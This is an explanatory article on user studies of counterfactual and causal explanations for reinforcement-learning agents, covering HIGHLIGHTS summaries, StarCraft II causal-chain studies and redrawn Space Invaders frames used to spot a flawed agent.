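# User studies of counterfactual explanations for agent behavior

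## What participants are shown and what is measured

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to change for a decision to come out differently, or what would have happened after a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the software would have approved the same application with a higher income. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for programs that classify one case at a time. Since the late 2010s, they have also built them for agents, programs that choose one action after another in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road. In a user study, researchers show participants the explanations and test what they can then work out about the agent.

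### Agents, rewards and world models

An agent's state is its situation at a given moment, and its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Most of the agents in these experiments learned their policies by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the agent's actions bring rewards from the environment, given as positive or negative numbers. Training favors actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole run, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from the state value, which is the total expected from a state without specifying an action.

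This example simplifies the grid world in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) and uses invented numbers. The agent carries a blue key and must reach a blue lock by one of two separate corridors. The lower corridor, to the right, takes four steps and has one icy square. The upper one takes six steps and has no ice. The agent gains 20 points for opening the lock and loses 1 point per step. Crossing an icy square loses it another 15 points one time in ten, or 1.5 on average. Moving right is therefore worth 20 − 4 − 1.5 = 14.5 points, and moving up is worth 20 − 6 = 14. Stepping left, away from both corridors, is worth 12.5 because going there and back adds two steps. The agent moves right because that has the highest expected score.

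An agent can learn these values from experience without learning to predict how its environment changes. A world-model agent also learns to make those predictions and uses them to train or plan; in the grid, it could simulate both corridors before taking a step. It represents its situation as a latent state, a list of numbers that need not individually correspond to anything a person would name. The term "world model" has no settled meaning, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, but the team insists that a useful model predicts how the environment changes under the agent's actions. It also warns that a system can generate strikingly realistic video of the future and still be an unreliable basis for control. That warning is also relevant to showing people an agent's predicted future, since they can easily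 mistake a realistic picture for a correct one.

### Four explanations of one move

A person watches the agent head for the ice and asks why it did not go up.

A counterfactual state explains the agent's choice by showing an altered grid. If a second icy square is added to the lower corridor, the value of moving right falls to 13 points while moving up stays at 14, so the agent goes up. By comparing the two grids, the viewer can infer that the agent detects ice and weighs it against distance.

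A counterfactual action keeps the grid the same and shows the path the agent did not take. Here, that path takes six steps, crosses no ice and scores 14 points, compared with an expected 14.5 for the path the agent chose. Gajcin and Dusparic describe one method of this kind that runs both choices forward for a fixed number of steps and reports the outcomes that occur on only one of the two paths.

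A causal chain explains in words why the agent chose an action, for example that moving right shortens the path, a shorter path loses fewer points, and the total is therefore higher. The chain comes from a diagram whose arrows link actions, features of the situation and rewards. If the chain is long, the explanation may keep only the first and last links so that there is less to read.

A latent intervention needs access to the agent's internals. For example, one number in a world-model agent's latent state might rise with the amount of ice ahead. An experimenter raises that number, leaves the grid unchanged, and observes whether the agent now predicts a slip and whether it turns upward. Among the early user studies, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to this. Its method takes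 the numbers in which an agent encodes a frame of the game Space Invaders, shifts them until another action becomes more likely, and turns the result back into a picture. Participants saw the pictures but not the numbers, and the method did not involve a world model. Olson and colleagues also had to work around "holes", combinations of numbers that match no realistic frame. Any latent intervention can run into the same problem. If the agent changes its action after a shift into a hole, the change may reveal little about its behavior in situations it can actually meet.

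### Validity and closeness

Given a state s in which the policy π picks action a, a counterfactual state s′ is meant to be as close to s as possible while making π pick a chosen alternative action a′, so that π(s′) = a′. When a neural network generates s′, neither property is guaranteed.

Validity is the share of altered states in which the agent takes the intended action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, measure it by feeding the altered states back to the agent. If a method generates 200 grids that should make the agent go up, and the agent goes up in 120 of them, validity is 0.6. The other 80 grids show the agent's behavior incorrectly, and a participant has no way to notice.

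Huber and colleagues use two measures of how close the counterfactual picture is to the original. Proximity adds up how far every color value has moved, divides by the largest possible total, and subtracts the result from 1. Sparsity is the share of color values that have not moved at all. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a picture of 100 pixels with three color values each has 300 numbers between 0 and 255. If drawing an extra icy square shifts 12 of those numbers by 100 each, the total change is 1,200 out of a possible 76,500, so proximity is 0.98 and sparsity is 0.96. Shifting all 300 numbers by 4 instead gives the same total and the same proximity, but sparsity falls to 0, and the viewer sees a faint haze with no object in it to reason about.

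Both measures also ignore time, which is Gajcin and Dusparic's main complaint. Suppose the grid contains a red lock somewhere above the agent. A state in which the agent holds a red key differs from the original in only one feature, and in it the agent might well go up. But to reach that state, the agent would have to walk back, find the red key and return, which takes many steps. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want closeness to include the number of steps between states, and want methods not to change anything the environment's rules fix, such as the position of a lock.

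### What the agent would do and what it would have done

Suppose the agent moves right and incurs the ice penalty, finishing with 20 − 4 − 15 = 1 point. Was moving right a mistake?

One way to answer is to intervene by sending the agent down each corridor many times and comparing the average scores. Moving right averages 14.5 points and going up averages 14, so moving right was the better choice. The other way is to reason about this particular run. Given that the ice did cause a penalty, going up would have brought 14 points, 13 more than the agent got. Both answers are correct, but they would give a viewer opposite impressions of the agent.

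Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places these questions on separate levels. The lowest level covers what one can learn by observing. The middle level covers "What if I do X?", which experiments can answer. The top level covers "What if I had acted differently?", which experiments alone cannot answer, because nobody can treat a patient and then go back and leave the same patient untreated. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same three levels. Answering the top question requires a model of how causes produce effects. The standard procedure is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the one event in question, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Unlike doctors, researchers who study simulated agents can replay a run with a different action if they have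 saved the state and the random draws.

The phrase "had the agent gone up" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something overrode the policy and pushed the agent up, with everything earlier unchanged. It can also mean that the policy stayed intact and the earlier conditions were different, perhaps because there was a second icy square. Philosophers call the second reading backtracking, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave it a general mathematical form. In the paper's example, Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + V, where U and V are background conditions. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U must be 1 and V must be −1. To find what Z would have been had Y been 3, one can override Y, which leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, or trace the change in Y back to X, which gives X = 2 and Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

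A counterfactual action fits the first reading. A counterfactual state is closer to the second, although methods that alter a few features and freeze the rest can ignore how the features depend on one another. People use both readings. In 2013 experiments cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues, participants backtracked more when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. The wording of a question in a user study can therefore change what participants imagine, before any explanation has an effect.

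### Tests with a right answer, and ratings

In action prediction, participants see a new situation without an explanation, such as a grid with ice in both corridors, and state what the agent will do. Guessing among three moves earns a third of the points on average, so interpreting a score requires knowing the number of options. Strategy identification asks what the agent is pursuing or reacting to, such as the ice, the distance or the color of the lock. Scoring can be strict. Huber and colleagues let participants tick up to two of six objects in Pac-Man and gave a point only to those who ticked the decisive object and no wrong one. Ticking Pac-Man itself did not affect the score.

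In flaw detection, participants see, for example, one agent that detects ice and one that does not, and say which is defective or what the defect is. In failure diagnosis, they see a bad outcome, such as the agent slipping, and say whether it missed the ice or accepted the risk. In agent choice, they get a goal, such as carrying glass without ever slipping, and pick the agent better suited to it. Agent choice also requires knowledge of the task, since a person can describe both agents perfectly and still misjudge which one suits the goal.

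People who do well on one of these tests may not do well on another. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of evaluation methods, cites a study in which people who drew a better diagram of a system did not predict it better. It also cites evidence that operators can run a simulated industrial process well even when they misunderstand how it works. The review recommends using more than one test, and pairing each prediction with a confidence rating and a reason.

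The same review prints the two questionnaires known as the Hoffman scales, after the psychologist Robert Hoffman. The satisfaction scale has seven statements, each rated on a five-point agreement scale. Participants rate whether the explanation lets them know how the system works, how to use it, and how accurate it is, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete, and useful to their goals. The trust scale has eight statements, including that the tool works well, that its outputs are predictable, that the participant can count on it to be correct, and that the participant is wary of it. Much of the trust scale is about how good the system is rather than how well the participant understands it, so a good explanation of a defective agent should lower the trust score.

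A third questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), measures effort. It grew out of Sandra Hart's work at a NASA research center in the 1980s. The score is a weighted average of ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high score is undesirable, but the extra effort may be worthwhile if accuracy also rises.

None of these ratings can replace a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each predict 500 actions and state how sure they are of each prediction.

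| | Correct predictions | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control condition | 300 of 500 | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| With explanation | 300 of 500 | 85% | 80% | 83% |

Nobody has learned to predict the agent from the explanation, but average confidence has risen by 21 points. The averages understate the loss. If, for simplicity, all right answers within a group have the same confidence, and so do all wrong answers, an overseer who double-checks the agent whenever confidence is under 60% would catch all 200 errors in the control condition and none with the explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, and that they sometimes overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it in detail.

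### Choosing the moments to show

An agent passes through far more states than anyone can review, and many of them are dull. Someone has to pick. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It scores the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action value:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

In the grid this is 14.5 − 12.5 = 2. A square where one move leads to the lock and another into a deadly trap would score far higher. The algorithm runs the agent through simulations, computes the score at each step, and keeps a short list of the highest-scoring moments. When a new moment scores higher than the lowest-scoring one on the list, it replaces it. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each. Each clip included ten states after the important one so that viewers could see what the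 action led to. Because the highest-scoring moments often resemble one another, a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one.

Amir and Amir took the formula from earlier work on student-teacher reinforcement learning, which used it to choose good moments for teaching, and they point out its weaknesses. When an agent has many possible actions, one of them is nearly always terrible, so the gap reflects a mistake the agent would never make. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead used the gap between the best and second-best action, which lowers the score in the grid from 2 to 0.5. The scores also come from the agent's own action values, which can make flaws harder to detect. An agent that does not register ice may give icy squares no special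 importance, so the summary may omit the moments that would expose this flaw. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best, and they also select moments by other criteria, such as how rare a situation is or how uncertain the agent is in it.

Later studies still use HIGHLIGHTS. Huber and colleagues used its DIV variant to choose which states to explain, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

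### Why the control condition matters

Amir and Amir tested their summary method, HIGHLIGHTS, by asking people to choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 rounds, and these averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. Each participant judged pairs using all three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random moments, and the first clips of the game, which are what someone would see by watching from the start until their time ran out.

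Participants' odds of picking the better agent were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with the first clips (odds ratio 12.09), but only 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half of all choices were right under a baseline, these ratios would raise the share to about 92% and 70%. The measured benefit of the summaries therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The larger ratio is partly due to the first clips misleading participants. With those clips, participants did worst on what should have been the easiest comparison, probably because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game and looked reckless.

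Participants' confidence did not always rise with their accuracy. In a second experiment with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips on accuracy, with an odds ratio of 3.06, but participants were no more confident with it. Amir and Amir had suggested a reason after the first experiment, namely that people who see a short summary do not know what it left out and may take it to be sufficient. The DIV variant improved accuracy further on the hardest pair of agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2 over the basic method, and confidence on that pair also rose.

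In studies of counterfactual explanations, the control group usually sees the same states and actions without an explanation. Huber and colleagues used this design, which separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of which moments are shown. However, participants who get explanations also see more pictures of the game. Olson and colleagues added a stricter comparison in which participants saw a real frame from the game, chosen for its similarity to the original, where the agent took a different action. If participants do better with a generated counterfactual state than with the real frame, the benefit can't come only from seeing a second picture.

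## StarCraft II agents explained by causal chains

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. Many actions bring a benefit only much later. For example, building more supply depots lets a side support a larger army, which can then destroy more of the enemy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built explanations from causal chains like this one and tested them on 120 people.

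The agent played a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers, and attack. Nine variables described its situation, including how many workers, depots, barracks and soldiers it had and how many enemy units and buildings it had destroyed. The agent was model-free, meaning it did not learn to predict the game.

### A graph whose arrows carry actions

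A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes it from its causes. Madumal and colleagues extended this to an action influence model, in which every arrow belongs to an action and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For example, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of depots and barracks only when the agent trains soldiers. With Aₙ for soldiers, S for depots, B for barracks and Aₘ for the training action, the equation is

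Aₙ = F(S, B), used only when the action is Aₘ.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes the same structure as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand, and software estimated the equations while the agent trained. The software recorded the state, action, reward and next state at each step of play. It then sampled random batches of these records and updated only the equations for the recorded action. A step in which the agent built a depot therefore changed only the equation that calculates the number of depots from the number of workers. Linear regression was accurate enough in most cases.

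The result is a small predictor of the game, but the agent never uses it, so an explanation based on it could be right about StarCraft II and wrong about the agent. As a check, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. They found the variable furthest from the value its equation gave and picked the action attached to that equation. Their predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard test environments, the best accuracies ranged from 56.9% to 86.0%.

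### Why not build barracks?

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks.

The software first follows the arrows from the action the agent took. More depots lead to more soldiers, who destroy more units and buildings. It then follows the arrows from the other action, where more barracks also lead to more soldiers and more destruction. Next, it uses the equations to work out when building barracks would have been the better choice. Those conditions match the real situation except that there are 3 depots instead of 1. Finally, it discards everything the two cases share, which leaves only the difference in depots.

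A template turns this into a sentence saying that building a depot is more desirable because it brings more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out the 1, the 3 and any mention of barracks. The contrast determines which variable goes into the answer, but the same sentence would answer "Why build a depot?" equally well. Participants also saw the relevant part of the graph next to the text.

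The situation with three depots resembles a counterfactual state, but the agent might not choose barracks there, even though the equations give barracks as the better choice. Madumal and colleagues checked accuracy in the agent's real situations and did not test the validity of altered ones like this.

### The 120-person study

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. The control group saw only the gameplay. The second group got "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that states which variable an action is likely to increase and shows this in a diagram. The third got the causal chains described above, which the paper calls abstract. The fourth got a detailed version that broke the actions in the graph into smaller ones.

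Participants first learned to recognize the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask "Why?" or "Why not?" about any action, as often as they liked. All participants then made eight predictions about the agent's actions, each after a new 10-second clip. They could solve four of these with a causal chain from the earlier clips, though with different numbers. The other four required combining chains from different clips, and participants did slightly worse on those.

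Participants earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction, for a maximum of 16. A participant could therefore score 8 by answering "I don't know" eight times or by getting four predictions right and four wrong. The control condition averaged 8.53, barely more than the score for answering "I don't know" every time.

Almost nobody answered "I don't know". When Madumal and colleagues rescored that answer as 0, the four group means fell by at most 0.10 points. With 30 people in each group, the drops amount to about six such answers among 960 predictions. The scores are therefore very close to twice the number of correct predictions.

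| Condition | Mean score (of 16) | Rescored mean | Correct predictions (of 8) | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal chains | 10.90 | 10.90 | 5.5 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal chains | 10.20 | 10.10 | 5.1 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 | 4.5 | 0.930 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 | 4.2 | |

Only the abstract chains were significantly better than no explanation, with a gain of about 1.2 correct predictions out of eight (confidence interval roughly 0.25 to just over 2). They were also significantly better than the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps the p-values for these two comparisons, but its table and rescored analysis agree on the order given here. The detailed chains did not differ significantly from the abstract ones, so the study does not show that the extra detail did harm.

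It is less clear how the groups compare with guessing. The paper mentions three options and says they include "I don't know", which could mean that people chose between three actions or only two, plus that answer. Guessing would give 2.7 correct predictions on average with three actions and 4 with two. If there were only two, people who had only watched the game could hardly predict the agent.

Participants also rated the explanations after each clip. They rated the abstract chains as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations. But they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than with either baseline, even though their predictions improved. Their trust in the agent also did not change significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer interaction to develop, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy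 player.

Among people who saw the abstract chains, those who asked more questions did not score significantly higher. If each answer taught people something, scores would likely rise with the number of questions, although a group of 30 is too small to rule out such a relationship.

### Adding the actions that come next

Madumal and colleagues then studied how people explain an agent's behavior. In a preliminary study for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. Besides the agent's actions and the features of its situation, participants most often mentioned time, typically a later action that the current one made possible. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C,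 and Madumal and colleagues call the later action the distal action.

*Distal Explanations* acknowledges that the original equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. To address this, the new method also adds a decision tree, a flowchart of threshold questions trained to reproduce the agent's choices. To answer a "why not" question, the software changes the values the questions test until the tree picks the other action. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99, just under the tree's threshold of 2, makes the tree choose barracks instead. This state is a counterfactual for the tree, which matched the agent's actions 97.4% of the time in StarCraft II, and it could not occur in a real game because barracks come in whole numbers.

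A recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, predicts the distal action. When the agent trains soldiers, the original explanation is that this increases their number, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer soldiers than the best number, 18, and that training more enables an attack.

The main study had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II software. In the adversarial scenario, the agent fought an enemy base, and in the rescue scenario, it retrieved a missing unit by air. In the collaborative scenario, the participant and the agent each controlled part of the map and had to build a series of structures together. Every participant went through all three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with the original causal chains and one with distal explanations, and the pairing of scenario and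 explanation varied between participants. Each scenario ended with four questions, so 30 people gave 120 answers in total for each pairing.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chains | Distal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario, but they beat the original chains significantly only in the collaborative one. The table also includes a partial repeat of the 2020 experiment, comparing the original chains with no explanation. The original chains did better in all three scenarios, but the difference reached significance only in the adversarial one, which is closest to the first study, and even there it depended on the test. A test that treated all 120 answers as independent gave p = 0.019, while one that compared participants' scores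 gave p = 0.056. The second test is more reliable because four answers from one person are not independent.

The large gain in the collaborative scenario needs careful reading because participants were asked "What would you do next?" rather than what the agent would do. The right answer was the action that best supported the agent. In a task where each structure makes the next one possible, an explanation that names what an action enables comes close to giving the building order. Something similar may have helped in the other two scenarios, where the test asked for the agent's next action and the explanations had described which actions follow which. People can learn that order, which is real knowledge about the agent, without comparing its choice with an alternative.

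The ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, participants gave distal explanations the top mark about twice as often as causal chains on all four rating questions. In the other scenarios, only one of the eight comparisons was significant.

### A graph learned from play

All of these graphs were drawn by hand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as the shortcoming of the approach, and *Distal Explanations* concedes that doing so may become infeasible in larger environments. Yu, Ruan and Xing used software to find the arrows by testing which variables remain related when others are held fixed, but this becomes very slow as the number of variables grows.

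Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, use a faster method and object to attaching arrows to actions. They argue that in a game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base is always present because those units can only attack, so a viewer learns little from it beyond what watching the game would show. Their graphs instead connect features that experts chose, such as the number of barracks or of each type of soldier on either side.

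For each pair of these features, the software estimates how much a change in one affects the next change in the other, with the remaining features held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. A global graph summarizes many games, while a local causal model shows the arrows and their strengths in one situation. The arrows are causal only if the chosen features include everything relevant. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs describe the agent's behavior and do not recover its internal reasoning. In a small version of MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game used in research, the local models predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree.

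Eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years of experience, tried the system in MicroRTS over video calls. They answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later, with local causal models for some questions and under a control condition for others. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the local models and 4 of 8 in the control condition.

Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparison. Judging by the totals, each person probably answered one question in each condition. If so, four people were right with the local model and wrong without it, and nobody showed the reverse. Even if the condition made no difference, four people whose results differed would all do better in the same condition one time in eight.

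The two conditions also differed in more than the causal graph. Participants in the control condition saw SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributed to a decision, and could look back at earlier states. Participants with the local model could not look back. The local model stayed on screen during the test, so the result does not show that anyone could predict the agent without the explanation. One sample question asked which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers. Someone can answer that by following an arrow, with little idea of how the agent plays.

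Participants gave the local models average ratings of 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and trust, but they rated no alternative for comparison. One player was initially puzzled by two arrows showing that heavy and ranged soldiers each reduce the other, and the experimenter had to explain that this was a trade-off in production. Both arrows disappeared under a stricter threshold in Zhang and colleagues' robustness check on a global graph, so the player may have been puzzled by a weakly supported link.

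### Contrast or graph?

The improvement in the 120-person study could come from the counterfactual contrast, the chain that links an action to its goal, or both. Participants in the causal groups could ask both "why" and "why not" questions, and no group was limited to one kind. The chain seems the more likely source, since the printed "why not" answer leaves out the alternative. The relevant-variable group also had text and a diagram, but not the path from the action to the goal, so a diagram alone is probably not enough.

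The later studies do not settle the matter. Distal explanations changed the source of the contrast, added numbers and named a later action, all at once. *CausalXRL* compared a graph with a different set of tools. An earlier experiment, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), varied the contrast without using a causal graph. Its 82 participants saw pairs of explanations of an agent's behavior, some listing all the expected consequences and others only those that differed from the second-best option. But participants only chose which explanation helped them more, and the experiment did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do.

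Researchers have separated the effects of different types of explanation more cleanly for programs that do not act over time. Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people such a system in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust, while "why not" explanations led to lower understanding, though performance was still adequate.

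Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit with 3 drinks instead of 4, and the causal version that he was over it because he had 4. People who got counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for neither. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and neither was significant. Participants were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations than with the causal ones, and trusted the app more. The counterfactual explanations also contained more information, since they gave a number of drinks that would have changed the result.

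Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, removed most of that advantage by giving the same content in an "if" sentence or a "because" sentence. Their 177 participants found the "if" version more helpful but predicted the program's decisions equally well with either. In a second experiment, 173 people made their own decisions, such as whether to drive, and were more accurate overall with "if" explanations. This benefit appeared only in cases with a good outcome, where the "if" sentence mentions the danger. People did better with "because" sentences in cases with a bad outcome, where those sentences mention the danger instead.

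These results suggest that contrastive explanations increase people's satisfaction more reliably than they improve people's predictions, but the results concern single decisions and one-sentence causes, not chains of actions. To separate the effect of the causal graph from that of the contrast, researchers would have to show the same clips of an agent to four groups, giving one the causal graph, one a contrast that states the alternative, one both, and one neither. None of the StarCraft II or MicroRTS studies did this.

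## Space Invaders frames redrawn to expose a blind agent

The causal chains for StarCraft II needed a short list of named variables, such as the number of barracks. An agent that plays from the screen receives only pixels, so the most direct way to show what would have changed its action is another picture. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that redraws frames from Atari games to do this. In 2021, Olson and colleagues tested whether such frames could help people find a defective agent. Both studies used Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at approaching aliens and takes cover under three barriers.

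### How the system redraws a frame

The agent condenses the last four frames into 256 numbers, its latent state, and its final layer turns those numbers into a probability for each action. Olson and colleagues trained several neural networks to produce a similar frame in which the agent would act differently, for example by shooting instead of moving right. The training data were 40 million recorded steps of the agent's play, with about one action in five chosen at random.

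An encoder network compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a discriminator network learns to predict the agent's action distribution from them. Training rewards the encoder for making the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible, so the encoder removes information that would reveal the action. For example, if the agent usually moves right when its ship is near the left edge, the encoder has to remove the ship's position.

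The generator takes the 16 numbers and an action distribution and draws a frame. During training, it receives the agent's real action distribution and learns to reproduce the original frame. Since the 16 numbers no longer contain the ship's position, the generator has to infer it from the action distribution, so it learns to draw the ship where an agent with those probabilities would typically be. A different distribution then produces a different frame.

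How much the redrawn frame differs from the original depends on how heavily training penalizes the encoder for leaking information about the action. If the penalty is light, the generator can nearly ignore the action distribution, so the frame hardly changes. A very heavy penalty leaves so little information in the encoder's 16 numbers that the redrawn frames stop looking like the game.

The system still needs a suitable action distribution. Setting "shoot" to 100% could produce an unrealistic picture, because that distribution may be unlike any the agent produces. Olson and colleagues instead search the agent's own latent space for a nearby point at which shooting is likely. To avoid the holes in that space, they trained a further network, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, to translate the 256 numbers into a smoother space of 128 numbers and back. The search starts at z₀, the point for the current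 frame, and moves in small steps that reduce

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(z)),

where p(z) is the probability of the desired action at point z. The first term grows with the distance from the start, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.1, so the move pays off if it adds less than 2.1 to the squared distance. The agent's final layer then converts the end point into an action distribution, and the generator draws the new frame from that distribution and the original 16 numbers.

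This procedure does not check the validity of the finished frame. Huber and colleagues later measured validity for the two agents in the flaw-detection study and found it was only 18% for the normal agent and 17% for the flawed agent.

### How real the frames looked

The 2019 study had 30 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated the realism of 30 images from 1 to 6. Ten images came from the game, ten from the full system, and ten from a stripped-down version without the encoder, the discriminator or the smoothed latent space. The game's images averaged 4.97, the full system's 4.00 and the stripped-down version's 1.93. An existing method for explaining image classifiers did poorly on the same task, returning either an unchanged frame or one covered in speckle.

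Olson and colleagues reported that the gap between real and redrawn frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). This is weak evidence that the redrawn frames are realistic, because the gap is almost a full point, about a third of the gap between the real frames and those from the stripped-down version. The redrawn frames were often a little blurry, and small objects such as shots sometimes vanished. A missing shot could mislead a viewer into thinking the agent would have acted differently without it, when the generator had only failed to draw it.

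Participants in the same study then had an in-person tutorial, because many found the idea of a counterfactual confusing. They looked at ten pairs of original and redrawn frames, each with a third image that highlighted the changes. Olson and colleagues used a formula to select the moments, and for each one the system chose the alternative action that required the largest move in the smoothed latent space. This presumably made the changes easier to see, but it favored large changes over the smallest ones that would alter the action.

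Participants rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing the pairs. Fifteen ratings rose, eight fell and seven stayed the same (p = 0.098). The 2021 paper reports the realism scores but leaves these ratings out.

Olson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a test with a right answer would have been better. They were wary of action prediction because an agent's choices can be counterintuitive even to someone who has seen explanations. They based this concern on *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a simple strategy game by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at the same university. The study had 124 participants and compared four conditions: each of two types of explanation alone, both together, and neither. For their 2021 study, Olson and colleagues chose flaw detection instead of action prediction.

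### Which agent has the faulty sensor?

The 2021 study used two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one normal and one unable to see its own ship. Sixty people who were not machine learning experts were told that one agent had a sensor fault. They had to say which one, or answer "can't tell", both before and after seeing explanations. They also had to identify the fault from four candidates.

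Half of them saw redrawn frames, and the other half saw similar real frames retrieved from past play.

| Second picture | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn frame | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Retrieved real frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 (17%) |

Before the explanations, 36 of the 60 participants picked the right agent, compared with 30 expected by chance, so the fault was evidently hard to spot without help. After seeing redrawn frames, 27 people (90% of their group) picked the right agent, but at least nine of them did not name its flaw. In the other group, fewer people named the flaw than the seven or eight expected from random choice among four candidates.

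### A ship that never moved

The redrawn frames exposed the blind agent because its ship stayed where it was in all of them, while other objects changed. In the normal agent's frames, the ship moved too.

The difference comes from how the encoder is trained. The normal agent uses its ship's position to choose an action, so the position helps the discriminator and the encoder has to drop it. The generator then redraws the ship according to the new action distribution. The blind agent's choices don't depend on its ship's position, so the encoder can keep the position among its 16 numbers with little penalty, and the generator uses it to redraw the ship in the same place whatever action it is given.

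This also explains how frames with such low validity could be useful. Huber and colleagues point out that this task only requires the ignored object never to change and the others to change often. Participants did not need to know whether the agent would really have taken the other action. Huber and colleagues found that the frames from their own generator, which had higher validity, also left the blind agent's ship in place. They expected those frames to reveal the flaw equally well but did not test this on people.

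Retrieved frames, by contrast, always pass the validity check, because the agent actually took the other action in each one. But the ship moves constantly in a real game, so a similar frame from another moment will probably show it in a different place even if the agent ignores it. A viewer comparing the two frames will notice that the ship has moved and may conclude that its position matters to the agent.

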